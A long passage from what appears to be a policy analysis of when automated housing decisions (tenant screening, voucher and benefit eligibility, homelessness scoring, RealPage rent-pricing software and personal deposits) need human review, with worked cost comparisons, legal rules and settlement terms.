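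HUD can't abolish disparate-impact claims by deleting its regulation. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them, but required a robust causal connection between the policy and the disparity (National Law Review, *HUD Proposes Changes to Its Implementation of the Fair Housing Act’s Disparate*, 2026). If HUD removes the regulation, courts will decide what plaintiffs have to prove (Lehman, *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, 2026), and different courts could apply different tests to the same screening product.

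Federal enforcement is likely to shrink before the law narrows. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* notes that the Justice Department has already removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI, the civil rights law for recipients of federal money. States may fill part of the gap. Fourteen state attorneys general said in September that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including in housing. A landlord operating in several states would be unwise to redesign its screening around HUD's current priorities.

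### Whether uniform criteria are fairer than discretion

Some screening companies advertise automated screening as less likely to discriminate than people are, and the claim has some merit. Paired tests and interviews with small landlords have shown how unfair informal judgement can be. HUD's guidance treats waiving a requirement for white applicants but not for similar Black applicants as intentional discrimination, and a landlord who never makes exceptions can't discriminate in this way. WinnResidential had a related reason for hiding criminal records. Its executives worried that leasing staff would decide with their own commissions in mind.

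A uniform rule treats applicants equally only if its data is equally accurate for all of them. People with common names are more likely to be confused with someone else, so a rule against eviction records is harsher on them even when the landlord applies it to everyone. A rule can also be consistently wrong, as SafeRent's formula was if it ignored every housing voucher, as the plaintiffs claimed.

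The argument for uniformity is mainly against letting reviewers make exceptions, and it gives no reason to skip checking the facts. A reviewer can establish that an eviction record belongs to someone else or that a prosecutor has dropped a charge without using discretion, but needs discretion to decide that a ten-year-old conviction shouldn't matter. The National Apartment Association has asked HUD to stop requiring this kind of judgement, which it calls individualized assessment. Landlords could still verify records without making such assessments.

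The law also requires some exceptions. The Fair Housing Act counts it as discrimination to refuse a reasonable change to the rules when a disabled person may need one, so a landlord can't apply every rule without looking at the circumstances. Landlords can limit the risk of favouritism by writing down the grounds for an exception in advance and giving the decision to someone who earns no commission on it. WinnResidential's executives wanted a more senior person to decide, but the leasing agent refused Mikhail without seeing the record or passing the case to anyone who could.

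### Which screening outputs need prior review

The four classes separate outputs that often appear in the same screening report.

| Screening output | Class | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval on the standard terms | Automatic action with sample audit | None |
| Refusal on a verified fixed criterion | Automatic action with review on request | The applicant has confirmed the figure, and no voucher, guarantor or disability affects how the rule applies |
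| Refusal on a score | Prior review | The reviewer has the records and finds a reason in them to refuse |
| Refusal on a matched record | Prior review | The reviewer can see the full record |
| Refusal because of a suspected forgery | Prior review | The reviewer contacts the employer or bank |
| Refusal on a label or score alone, with no access to the records | Not used at all | None |

A mistaken approval mostly harms the landlord, who can use an audit to find out how often it happens. But an approval that requires a larger deposit can harm the applicant, who may be unable to pay it.

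The main exception to the rule that a person should review refusals before they take effect is a refusal based on a verified fixed criterion. If the landlord publishes its income limit, the software shows the applicant the income it will use, and she confirms that it is correct, she has already done most of what a reviewer would do. If one such refusal in 200 is still wrong and a reviewer would catch half of those, a review prevents an average of $7.50 of harm, using the earlier figure of $3,000 per wrongful refusal, but costs $30. At $10,000 per wrongful refusal, it prevents $25 of harm, which is still less than the cost. If she disputes the income or mentions a voucher, a guarantor or a disability, a person should review the case before the landlord refuses her. In the EU, Article 22 would generally require a person to take part anyway.

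The case for prior review is strongest for matched records. In the earlier example, about a quarter of the matched applicants had no eviction record of their own. If reviewers catch half of those errors and the other invented values stay the same, each review prevents about $380 of harm and costs about $64. Leaving the flat empty for another day while the applicant responds raises the cost to about $125, still well below the harm prevented. A real landlord's rate of false matches may be much lower, but even at 5 percent, the harm prevented would roughly equal the cost of a review that caused no delay.

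Scores are the most difficult case because the reviewer can't check the prediction, even after she corrects wrong records and takes account of a voucher that the formula left out. A landlord can reasonably use a low score to decide which files need a closer look, but should refuse an applicant only if the reviewer finds a specific reason in the file, such as recent unpaid rent that the applicant doesn't dispute. This rule will sometimes make landlords accept risky applicants whom an accurate score would have flagged. Vendors could strengthen the case for relying on scores by letting independent researchers test them against what tenants actually did. A landlord shouldn't use a score at all for voucher holders if the formula leaves out the voucher.

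## Eligibility for vouchers, public housing and housing benefits

A housing authority that issues vouchers mostly applies criteria set by law, while a private landlord can largely choose its own. Errors are therefore easier to identify than in tenant screening, because a reviewer can check whether a family's income is below the limit but not whether an applicant would have been a good tenant. The authority is also usually a public body, so it must often give people reasons for its decisions and a hearing.

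Errors in these decisions can also do more harm than a landlord's mistaken refusal, after which the applicant can try another flat. A family that wrongly loses a voucher covering 69 percent of an $1,850 rent loses about $1,277 a month and may wait years for another voucher.

### Calculations and inferences

Some outputs in these programmes are calculations. A voucher household generally pays about 30 percent of its adjusted income in rent, so for a household with a confirmed adjusted income of $24,000 a year, the software sets the share at $600 a month. A person who repeats the calculation adds almost nothing, and a sample audit should quickly find a systematic fault, such as a missing deduction for children.

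Other outputs are inferences about a person, such as a flag that a claim is probably fraudulent or a prediction that a homeless man will be hospitalized. Like tenant scores, they can be wrong even when the underlying data is correct.

Whether an output needs review depends more on whether someone has confirmed the facts than on how simple the software is. Data matches are easy to mistake for calculations, but using them can require an inference. Suppose a family declares an income of $18,000 and the state's wage records show $26,000. The $8,000 difference is arithmetic, but to conclude that the family now earns $26,000, the authority must infer that nobody has lost a job since the employer filed its report. If the authority simply adopts the higher figure, the family's share of the rent goes up by $200 a month.

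### Hearings before aid ends

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the government must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. The Court reasoned that an eligible person who loses benefits may have nothing to live on while waiting for a later hearing. It required that recipients have an impartial decision-maker, a chance to present evidence and question the witnesses against them, and a decision that states its reasons. The case concerned people who already received benefits, and the federal voucher rules likewise give participants more protection than applicants.

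*Informal hearing for participant* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025) sets out the rules for families who already have vouchers. *Informal review for applicant*, from the government's continuously updated online edition (eCFR), covers families who have applied for them.

| Decision by the housing authority | What the household can request | When it takes place |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses an applicant | Informal review | After the refusal |
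| Ends a voucher because of something the family did or failed to do, or a long absence | Informal hearing | Before payments end |
| Sets a participant's income and subsidy | An explanation, then an informal hearing | The rule doesn't say |
| Sets the number of bedrooms a participant's voucher covers | An explanation, then an informal hearing | The rule doesn't say |
| Sets the number of bedrooms an applicant's voucher covers | Nothing under this rule | Not applicable |
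| Refuses more time to find a flat | Nothing under this rule | Not applicable |

Only the hearing on ending a voucher comes close to review before a decision takes effect. The authority can't stop paying until the family's time to request a hearing has run out and any hearing has finished, as HATC (2020), a local housing authority, explains in its procedures. But the family has to request the hearing, so if software drafts and sends a termination notice and the family doesn't reply, the voucher can end without anyone having looked at the case.

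Families who do ask for a hearing get more protection than a private landlord has to provide. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the family can bring a lawyer, question witnesses and see the relevant documents beforehand. The authority can't rely on a document it refused to show them, which should make it hard to defend a termination with a secret score. The hearing officer has to decide the facts on the balance of the evidence and give reasons in writing.

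The rules date from before authorities could delegate much judgement to software, so they have two gaps. First, the hearing officer can be anyone except the person who made or approved the decision, or that person's subordinate. If software made the decision and nobody approved it, this rule excludes nobody, so the manager who configured the software could hear the case. Second, an authority doesn't have to hold a hearing on "general policy issues or class grievances". Families can argue that the software got their income wrong, but the authority might refuse to hear an argument that the formula is wrong for everyone. A sample audit is therefore more likely than a hearing to correct a faulty formula.

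Applicants get much less protection. They can object only after the refusal, in writing or in person, to someone who didn't make the decision. Pro Bono Desk Manual's *2.4.3 Procedure*, a guide for volunteer lawyers, reports that many refusals rest on inaccurate or out-of-date information, and it advises lawyers to ask for the family's file when they request the review. An authority could find many of these errors by checking the file before it refuses.

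### Income matches and recertification

Housing authorities must use data matching when they periodically recertify a household, which means confirming that it still qualifies and recalculating its subsidy. eCFR's *Disclosure and Verification of Social Security Numbers and Employer Identification Numbers* requires them to check tenants' jobs and income against HUD's Enterprise Income Verification system, and they can face penalties if they don't use it.

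The same rules restrict what an authority can do with a match. If a state wage agency or federal agency reports an undisclosed employer, or income substantially different from what the family declared, HUD or the authority must ask the employer or other source for the facts, and can also check with the family. It must then notify the family in writing of any adverse finding and allow them to contest it, and it can't reduce or end their assistance until the required notice period ends. If a wage record still lists a job that a tenant left in March, the employer's reply should reveal this before her rent goes up.

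This is close to prior review, but the rules require a second source and don't expressly require a person. When HUD wrote them in the 1990s, verification meant an employee writing to an employer. Software can now query a payroll database and treat the result as confirmation. That helps if the database is independent of the first record, but not if both contain data from the same mistaken report.

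The rules also let an authority skip verification when the sums are too small to justify the expense. That makes sense if the authority then leaves the rent unchanged. But if it raises the rent based on the unverified match, the tenant pays for any error that checking would have caught.

HUD has also proposed verifying more people's status. Its February proposal, *Housing and Community Development Act of 1980* (2026), would implement the law that bars many noncitizens from housing assistance by requiring authorities to verify the citizenship or eligible immigration status of every applicant and recipient. As with court records in tenant screening, even a low error rate would wrongly flag many people, for example those whose records predate their naturalisation. The Code of Federal Regulations currently allows a family to request a hearing within 30 days of the relevant notice.

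The harshest recertification decisions may involve no inference. HUD (2009) told owners of subsidised buildings that they must end a tenant's assistance if she fails to provide the required information at recertification. Software can detect that a form is missing, but not that the tenant is in hospital or that the letter went to an old address. An employee may learn either fact from a five-minute phone call to the tenant before ending her assistance.

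### Britain's housing benefit flags

Housing benefit helps low-income tenants in Britain pay their rent. Local councils decide claims, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sends them a risk score for each one. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that the scoring tool weighs characteristics such as age, gender, number of children and type of tenancy. The tool does not use machine learning. When it marks a claim as high risk, council staff ask the claimant for evidence and recalculate the benefit if something has changed.

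In a pilot, 64 percent of the claims that the DWP algorithm marked as high risk were being paid the wrong amount. In use, the share was 37 percent in 2020–21, 34 percent in 2021–22 and 37 percent in 2022–23, according to figures that the privacy group Big Brother Watch obtained under freedom of information law. The Guardian's total for three years is more than 200,000 people reviewed whose benefit was correct. Those reviews cost about £4.4 million, roughly £22 each. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) says that hundreds of thousands of innocent people face these reviews every year, but the Guardian's total fits the cost figures better.

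Despite these figures, the tool may have been useful. Councils saved £2.71 for every pound they spent on the reviews in 2021–22, but neither source reports the share of claims in which councils would have found errors by choosing at random. If that share was 15 percent, the tool more than doubled it, but if it was 35 percent, the tool added nothing. Any agency that uses such a tool should also review some randomly chosen cases so that it can make this comparison.

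A flag led to a review, so the figures also don't mean that 200,000 people wrongly lost their benefit. If councils had automatically stopped paying every flagged claimant, about 65 percent of those decisions would have been wrong. If a reviewer costing £30 a case caught half of those errors, prior review would pay for itself whenever a wrongful cut did more than about £92 of harm. This ignores any correct cuts the reviewer blocked by mistake.

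The Independent's *Council threatens to evict woman after wrongly axing housing benefit* describes a far larger loss. Wandsworth Council stopped paying housing benefit to "Maya", a mother of three in London, in July 2021. Over the next three years she built up about £20,000 in rent arrears, and the council took her to court to evict her. After her lawyers threatened a High Court case, the council conceded within two days that it had acted unlawfully, and it paid her £19,281.06 in missing benefit.

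Maya's lawyers believe the DWP tool had probably marked her claim as high risk. The DWP said it didn't have enough information to check, and the council blamed an administrative error. The case is therefore weak evidence against the algorithm, but it does show the harm a wrongful termination can cause. The DWP also said, correctly, that councils review the claims and make the decisions. A council therefore can't treat a flag as a reason to stop paying.

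Britain's information regulator examined a sample of 11 councils and found no evidence that algorithms in welfare and social care had harmed claimants. But a sample that small could easily miss rare and severe errors.

### How councils use the scores in 2026

Councils now rely on the scores much less. DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy initiative for the financial year ending March 2027* (2026) funds them to review nearly all standard pension-age claims that year, at £30.13 per review. The budget of about £10.3 million would cover roughly 340,000 reviews. The DWP still sends a risk score for every live claim, but councils can use local knowledge to decide which claims to review first. If a council reviews everyone in the group, a bad score changes only the order of reviews and can't single anyone out for suspicion.

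For each claim, the council must consider all the details and evidence it holds, ask the claimant for more, and recalculate the award if necessary. It must also notify the claimant of the result, even when nothing changes.

The DWP tells councils to record these reviews under the code for a high-risk score referral, even if they found the case in another way. This will make the tool harder to evaluate, because any count of errors under that code will include both cases that the score selected and cases that a council officer chose.

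A review can still lead to an automatic loss of benefit. Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy* tells pensioners that being selected for review doesn't mean the council suspects them of anything, but that it will suspend their claim if they don't complete the review within a month. Some people who miss that deadline will be ill or confused by the form, so a council officer should try to contact claimants before suspending their claims.

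### When payment stops during the review

An agency can have a person review every flag and still harm claimants if it stops paying them in the meantime. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) included a diagram of the machine-learning checks, in which software flagged high-scoring claims for human review and claimants received no money until the review was over. After complaints from claimants and elected representatives, the DWP had by January 2024 stopped routinely suspending claims that its AI fraud detector flagged.

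Suspending payments during a review makes sense only when there is specific evidence against a claimant, such as proof that she never lived at the address. The usual argument for suspension is that it prevents losses to fraud, but it can withhold more from entitled households than it saves. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 claims worth £500 a month each, takes a month to review them, and finds 350 of them wrong, about the rate for the housing benefit tool. Suspending them all withholds £325,000 from 650 households who were entitled to it. It prevents at most £175,000 of overpayment, and probably much less, because many of the 350 would have been entitled to part of the money and the agency could recover some of the rest later.

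Agencies have also blocked overrides that would protect claimants. Big Brother Watch reports that one in three councils at one time used software to decide how closely to check new claims for housing benefit and council tax support. Officers could raise a claim's risk level but not lower it, so an officer who knew that the software had misjudged an honest claimant could not correct the rating.

Flagging some groups more often than others is a further problem. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* cites the Department for Work and Pensions' internal analyses of a model that scores requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the benefit that has replaced housing benefit for most working-age tenants. Those analyses found statistically significant disparities, and analyses of this and other tools found differences by age, nationality, relationship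 status and reported illness. Such disparities mean that some groups are reviewed more often and lose more if payments stop, though they don't by themselves prove that a model is less accurate for one group.

### Waiting lists

Most waiting-list rankings are calculations. An authority might give ten points for homelessness and five for living locally, then order applicants with equal points by the date they applied. Software can do this without prior human review if applicants can see and correct their points. When the authority finds a mistake, it should restore the applicant's original application date, because someone who rejoins at the bottom of the list may wait years longer.

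The federal rule on informal reviews covers refusals and doesn't mention losing a place in the queue. Some authorities offer reviews more widely. Alaska's state housing agency offers applicants a review when it removes a preference or otherwise worsens their position, according to AHFC's *Housing Choice Voucher*. It doesn't offer one to people it takes off the list because they didn't answer a letter or their mail came back.

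That exception is convenient for agencies, which can't keep offering vouchers to people they can't find. But it excludes some of the people most likely to need help, because homeless people move often and may have no reliable address. Before removing an applicant, an employee should try to reach them by phone, by email or through a shelter that knows them.

### Scores that rank homeless people

Many American communities have used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT to decide which homeless people to help first when there isn't enough housing for everyone. An interviewer asks about matters such as health, drug use and emergency room visits, then adds up the points. Single adults could score up to 17. Those who scored 8 or more were assessed for permanent supportive housing, which combines a home with services, and those who scored 4 to 7 were considered for shorter-term help.

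The score is a simple sum, but it is an inference about someone's vulnerability that depends on what they are willing to tell a stranger. A woman who conceals her drug use because she fears losing her children could score 7 instead of 8. In 2019 the research and training organisation C4 Innovations found that white people tended to score higher than people of colour. This difference could send more white people to permanent housing even if both groups needed it equally. OrgCode, a consultancy that helped create the questionnaire, announced in December 2020 that it would phase out the tool.

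Communities have replaced it in different ways. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, switched to a model based on county records in 2020. It predicts whether a person who stays homeless will be jailed, enter a psychiatric hospital or repeatedly visit emergency rooms within a year. People no longer have to disclose painful facts in an interview to get a high score. But the records contain little about someone who has just moved to the county or avoids hospitals, so that person could get a low score despite being very ill.

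A caseworker who has met the person may know things the questionnaire or records missed, and should be able to present that evidence before the city gives the home to someone else. Federal rules don't clearly guarantee this. For one homelessness programme, the Code of Federal Regulations requires written reasons and an independent review when a provider terminates someone's assistance, but these protections don't help a person who never receives assistance because of a low score.

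### Federal policy on high-impact AI

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets the policy for federal agencies' use of AI. Russell Vought issued the memorandum in April 2025 as director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. It defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, among other things, someone's rights or access to housing. A system can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision.

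The memorandum presumes that several housing-related uses of AI are high-impact, including decisions on access to public housing, decisions on continued eligibility for benefits, and fraud detection. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet minimum standards for these uses or stop them. They must test each system, assess its likely effects, monitor its performance, train the staff who use it and provide suitable human oversight. They must also offer, "when appropriate", a timely human review and a chance to appeal, but the standards do not require a person to check each decision before it takes effect. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, and small pilots are exempt.

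The policy mostly doesn't apply to local housing authorities. It governs federal agencies' own use of AI, including systems that others use on their behalf, and creates no rights for the public. Since local authorities, rather than HUD, decide who gets into public housing, the policy's reference to public housing covers less than it appears to. HUD would have to meet the policy's standards if it used machine learning to flag tenants for authorities to investigate, but an authority that bought the same software for its own decisions almost certainly wouldn't. In Colorado, the state's AI law might not cover that authority either, if the attorney general's office is right that the law exempts local government.

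The memorandum also excludes systems that only follow rules people wrote. An income match that flags any difference above $2,000 would therefore not count as AI, even if HUD ran it. British experience suggests that this is a poor criterion, since the housing benefit tool used no machine learning but still led to reviews of hundreds of thousands of people.

### Which eligibility outputs need prior review

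The same four classes apply to public programmes, although a legal right to a hearing still applies whatever the class.

| Eligibility output | Class | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval based on confirmed facts | Automatic action with sample audit | None |
| Refusal on a fixed limit | Automatic action with review on request | The applicant has confirmed the facts, and the authority can restore her place |
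| Small rise in a household's share of the rent | Automatic action with review on request | The income is confirmed, and the authority refunds errors |
| Cut or refusal based on a data match | Prior review | A second source confirms the match, and the household can respond |
| Fraud flag that selects a claim for review | Automatic action with sample audit | Payment continues, and the agency also reviews random claims |
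| Fraud flag that stops payment on its own | Not used at all | None |
| Place on a waiting list under published rules | Automatic action with review on request | The applicant can see her points and date |
| Removal from a list or programme for not replying | Prior review | An employee tries another way to reach the person |
| Low homelessness score that rules out housing | Prior review | A caseworker can add evidence |
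| Termination of assistance | Prior review | A person checks the case even if the household doesn't request a hearing |

The authority should take more care with a small rent increase when the household can't pay it. A family that falls behind because of a mistaken $60 increase could face eviction before it gets a refund, so the authority shouldn't act on the arrears while a review is pending.

### Whether prior review delays help

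The strongest objection to prior review in these programmes is that it would make people in urgent need wait. If an authority receives 600 applications a month and its staff can review 400, the backlog grows by 200 a month and reaches 1,200 families after six months. Most of those families may well be eligible.

This is a good reason not to review approvals in advance, but it doesn't apply to terminations. A family whose voucher is under review keeps its home as long as the authority keeps paying, so the delay costs public money but leaves the family no worse off. Staff who don't have to check every approval will have more time for terminations and disputed refusals.

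In the US rules on immigration status, HUD notes that a housing authority may provide assistance before it has verified eligibility, but must complete the verification later. An authority that does this should tell families clearly that the approval is provisional, because a family that gives up a cheap room and then loses its subsidy may end up worse off than if it had waited.

Quick approvals are harder to justify when help is scarce. If a city has ten supportive homes and 200 people who need them, a mistaken approval takes a home from someone else, and the city can't easily take it back. The city could fill eight of the homes immediately from the top of the list and hold two for a week while caseworkers look for people whose scores understate their need. Those two homes would then go to the people who need them most.

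## Rent, deposits and other prices

A landlord can refund an overcharge, so not every price needs human review before it takes effect. The need for review depends largely on whether the software sets a price for the flat or for an individual applicant. If it recommends $1,850 for a two-bedroom flat this week, every applicant sees the same figure. If it sets a larger deposit for one applicant because she has no recent rental history, the next applicant for the same flat may pay less.

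Software can set a rent for a particular applicant rather than for the flat. Suppose a woman views a flat on Tuesday and the software raises the rent on Wednesday. It is still pricing the flat if the increase applies to anyone who asks, but it is pricing the applicant if the increase applies only to her because her payslips show she could afford more.

When software misprices one flat, the landlord usually finds out, because the flat stays empty or is let within hours. But rents can be too high across a whole city without any one landlord noticing. An error in a price set for one applicant may also go unnoticed, because the applicant rarely knows what others paid.

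### How software recommends a rent

The best-known rent-setting products come from RealPage, a Texas company. They are called Lease Rent Options, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the website for a settlement with renters.

In simplified terms, such software forecasts demand from a building's signed rents, discounts, vacancies, applications and lease end dates, and from rents in other buildings. Suppose 12 leases end next month and the landlord wants to let all 12 flats. The software predicts that 14 renters would sign at $1,800, 12 at $1,850 and nine at $1,900, so it recommends $1,850. If the software lowered the target to nine flats, it would recommend $1,900 and leave three flats empty.

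Next, the software applies limits, often called guardrails. With a limit of 3 percent a day, a rent of $1,850 can't go below $1,794.50 or above $1,905.50 the next day. Finally, a manager accepts or overrides the recommendation, or the auto-accept setting puts it into effect.

Other landlords' data can enter this process at two points. In training, the developer uses past data to estimate how renters respond to prices. When the software runs, it may also use current data from nearby buildings to calculate today's recommendation.

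### The case against RealPage

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added several large landlords as defendants in January 2025. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the government alleged that RealPage used landlords' confidential data to calculate rents, hosted meetings where competitors shared sensitive information, and built features that limited price cuts or steered landlords towards similar prices. RealPage settled without admitting wrongdoing.

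Features that restrain price cuts can make a manager's review one-sided. Requiring a person to approve only price cuts would raise rents if the manager rejected some of them while every rise took effect. Suppose the software recommends ten rises of 3 percent and ten cuts of 3 percent over several months, each applied to the current rent. If the landlord accepts them all, a rent of $1,850 ends at about $1,833. If every rise is accepted automatically but a manager approves only half the cuts, it ends at about $2,135.

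The share of recommendations that managers accept is a poor measure of how much the software affects rents. Suppose confidential data adds $60 a month to every recommended rent. If managers accept half of the recommendations and otherwise charge what they would have charged anyway, the average rent is $30 a month higher, or $360 a year per flat.

The court has approved the settlement between the Justice Department and RealPage. Dixon (2026) reported the approval on 19 May in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* describes a final judgment of nearly 40 pages. North Carolina's own case against RealPage was still active then. The table gives the main terms as Reed Smith described them when the parties proposed the settlement.

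| Subject | What RealPage agreed to |
|---|---|
| Competitors' nonpublic data | The software can't use it while running, apart from narrow, temporary exceptions for properties with too little history of their own |
| Training data | Nonpublic data from other owners must be at least 12 months old and can't come from active leases |
| Geography | Specified models can't calculate effects for an area smaller than a state |
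| Guardrails | Limits must allow price cuts as readily as rises, and landlords can adjust them |
| Auto-accept | The landlord must set the parameters |
| Acceptance | RealPage can't require landlords to accept its prices |
| Oversight | A court-approved monitor can inspect the code, the training records and the way the software runs |

The geographic limit stops the software from using competitors' confidential data to learn about a local market. It is allowed to learn that rents across Texas rise in spring, but not how much more renters will pay in one Dallas neighbourhood. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* notes that a state is broader than the markets in the complaint.

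The terms last seven years, but the Justice Department can agree to end them after four. They don't require a person to approve each rent, and a landlord can still use auto-accept within parameters it has chosen. The main human check is the monitor, who examines the software itself.

### What the landlords' settlements add

Landlords have made separate settlements with the federal government, the states and renters. Greystar, one of the largest landlords in the country, agreed in 2025 to pay several states $7 million and, according to WSOC-TV, to stop using RealPage to set rents. In June 2026 a judge approved LivCor's $7 million settlement with nine states (MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026). In September the District of Columbia announced settlements worth $9.3 million with two more landlords (Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords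 In RealPage Case*).

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), a settlement filed in July, would bar Willow Bridge, a property manager based in Dallas, from using a product that requires it to accept recommended rents or rewards it financially for accepting them. Willow Bridge could use a product with a price floor only if it or the property's owner chose the floor by hand, without relying on other owners' nonpublic data. If Willow Bridge bought from a vendor other than RealPage, it would have to obtain a certificate that the product complies.

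Willow Bridge may not train its own pricing software on outside companies' nonpublic data of any age, which is a stricter rule than RealPage's. But the same judgment allows Willow Bridge to use any RealPage product that meets the terms of RealPage's settlement, so it can still benefit from models trained on competitors' year-old data.

Renters brought their own class action. On 15 October 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee approved settlements with 41 companies worth $359.9 million in total, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, a Swedish business report. The companies deny wrongdoing. The case continues against RealPage and the other defendants that aren't part of these settlements. A legal expert quoted in Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026) said the approval was "not the final word necessarily"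 on algorithmic pricing.

Refunds like these don't work well for this kind of harm. The class covers people who rented between October 2018 and November 2025, so some waited eight years for the court to approve any money. If three million renters shared the fund equally, each would receive about $120 before legal fees, which would repay four months of a $30 monthly overcharge.

### Why approving each rent doesn't fix the data

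Suppose a landlord responds to the RealPage case by turning off auto-accept and having a manager approve every recommended rent. The software recommends $1,850 for one flat. The manager checks the flat's size and condition, sees that similar flats nearby are advertised for $1,830 to $1,870, and approves the rent.

Checking the rent against advertised rents would catch a typing error or a flat listed with the wrong number of bedrooms. It wouldn't catch a rent that is $60 too high because the software used occupancy data from neighbouring buildings. The landlords of those buildings may have used the same software, in which case the advertised rents that the manager relies on as independent evidence would be too high as well. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to set rents for about a third of one- and two-bedroom flats in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham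 areas.

Even a perfectly diligent manager could miss almost every error of this kind. She would need to know what the rent would have been without the confidential data, and she can't work that out from the flat or the listings. More training or time wouldn't help.

The legal problem also doesn't depend on software making the decision. The proposed Willow Bridge judgment prohibits employees from using phone calls, text messages or meetings to seek competitors' nonpublic data for setting rents. A landlord breaks this rule if a manager phones a rival, learns how many of its flats are empty and sets a rent on that basis, even though a person made the whole decision. So human approval can't make the same information acceptable when it comes through software.

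Managers have little reason to resist a rent recommendation that is too high, because their landlords profit from high rents. Correcting an inflated rent mostly loses the landlord money, especially if competing buildings are charging the inflated rent too. In tenant screening, by contrast, a reviewer who corrects a false eviction record can gain the landlord a good tenant. The best argument for relying on managers' approval is that a manager who really decides independently breaks the link between competitors. The software would have much less effect if every landlord treated its recommendation as one opinion among several and often charged less.

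The remedy therefore has to limit the data that goes into the software. The software can still be useful, because a landlord can use its own records and the rents its competitors advertise. Under the Willow Bridge judgment, public data includes whatever someone who reasonably presents himself as a prospective renter could learn from a property, and data can be public even if a company charges for access to it.

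Limits on input data also have weaknesses. If most landlords in a city use the same program, it could lead them to charge similar rents even if it uses only public data. Year-old confidential data may still reveal how renters respond to prices, which is presumably why RealPage wants to keep training on it. Compliance is hard to verify from outside, so a landlord should get written confirmation from its vendor of what data the program uses in training and operation. A regulator or monitor can then check the code, which a leasing manager can almost never do.

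### State and city laws on rent software

New York changed its antitrust law in October 2025, effective that December. A landlord may not knowingly or recklessly set rents on the recommendation of software that collects data such as rents or vacancies from two or more owners or managers and processes it with an algorithm. The law applies to acting on the recommendation, so a manager's approval is no defence. The law doesn't distinguish clearly between public and confidential data. RealPage sued in November 2025, arguing that the law restricts lawful speech. New York landlords may want to check the case's status.

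California's law, Assembly Bill 325, took effect in January 2026 and applies to every industry. It prohibits companies from using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing anyone into adopting the price that such an algorithm recommends. An agreement to follow the software would be illegal even if managers approved every rent. A landlord who consults shared software voluntarily and without any agreement probably faces less legal risk in California than in New York.

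San Francisco banned rent-setting software that uses competitors' nonpublic data in 2024, and Philadelphia and Minneapolis later passed similar bans. Colorado's legislature passed a statewide ban in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. Colorado's law on automated decisions probably doesn't cover this software when it sets the same rent for every applicant.

Most of these rules limit data or coordination, because those are the source of the problem. A landlord can't avoid liability under any of them by adding a human reviewer.

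### Deposits set for one person

With deposits, by contrast, the fault often lies in something a reviewer can check. In the example from Colorado's August draft, the software's reason for a $2,500 deposit was the applicant's lack of recent rental history. Others had paid as little as $1,500 for flats of the same size.

The applicant may have lived with her parents, owned a house or rented abroad. A leasing agent could find this out in one phone call and ask for a reference or proof of mortgage payments. But under the Colorado Department of Law's draft, if missing information led to an adverse outcome, the company didn't have to accept more information until the person asked for human review. The landlord could therefore make her request a formal review to supply a fact the agent could have asked for at the start.

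The Act refers to similarly situated people, and the example also raises the question of who they are. If they are other applicants without recent rental history, they may all have paid $2,500, the same as she did. If they are people renting flats of the same size, she paid up to $1,000 more. The Department compared flats of the same size, which seems the better choice, because if a landlord could define similarity by the factors in its own software, no price would ever count as worse.

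Even so, $2,500 was within the range that others had paid. Her complaint would be weak if nine of ten tenants had paid $2,500 and one had paid $1,500, but strong if nine had paid $1,500. A landlord should therefore compare a personal deposit with the standard or median deposit for that type of flat, not the lowest one.

The applicant can't make this comparison herself. The August draft would have required the notice to give the main reason for the decision and, where a score was a main reason, the score itself. In one example, a score of 82 out of 100 for predicted property damage led to a larger deposit, and the landlord had to disclose the score and the rental history and credit data behind it. The draft allowed companies to disclose the range of outcomes other people received, but didn't require it. A landlord who wants applicants to notice mistakes should also include the standard deposit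 in the notice.

Neither Moore & Van Allen's summary of the adopted rules nor National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) mentions the deposit examples. Landlords should check that the adopted text includes these examples before relying on the comparison by flat size or the details of the notice.

### When a higher deposit amounts to a refusal

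Suppose an applicant has saved $4,500 and wants a flat at $1,850 a month. To cover the first month's rent and the deposit, she needs $3,700 if the deposit is one month's rent and $5,550 if it is two. The larger deposit would keep her from moving in, just as a rejection would, even though the landlord had formally accepted her.

Colorado already limits deposits to two months' rent, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Security Deposits & Post-Closing Occupancy Agreements*. The cap prevents the most extreme demands, but the landlord in this example would comply with it.

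If a deposit is mistakenly set too high, an applicant who can pay it suffers little harm, and review on request works well. She moves in, shows the landlord her good rental history, and gets the extra money back within weeks. But if she can't pay it, the flat will probably go to someone else before the review is finished.

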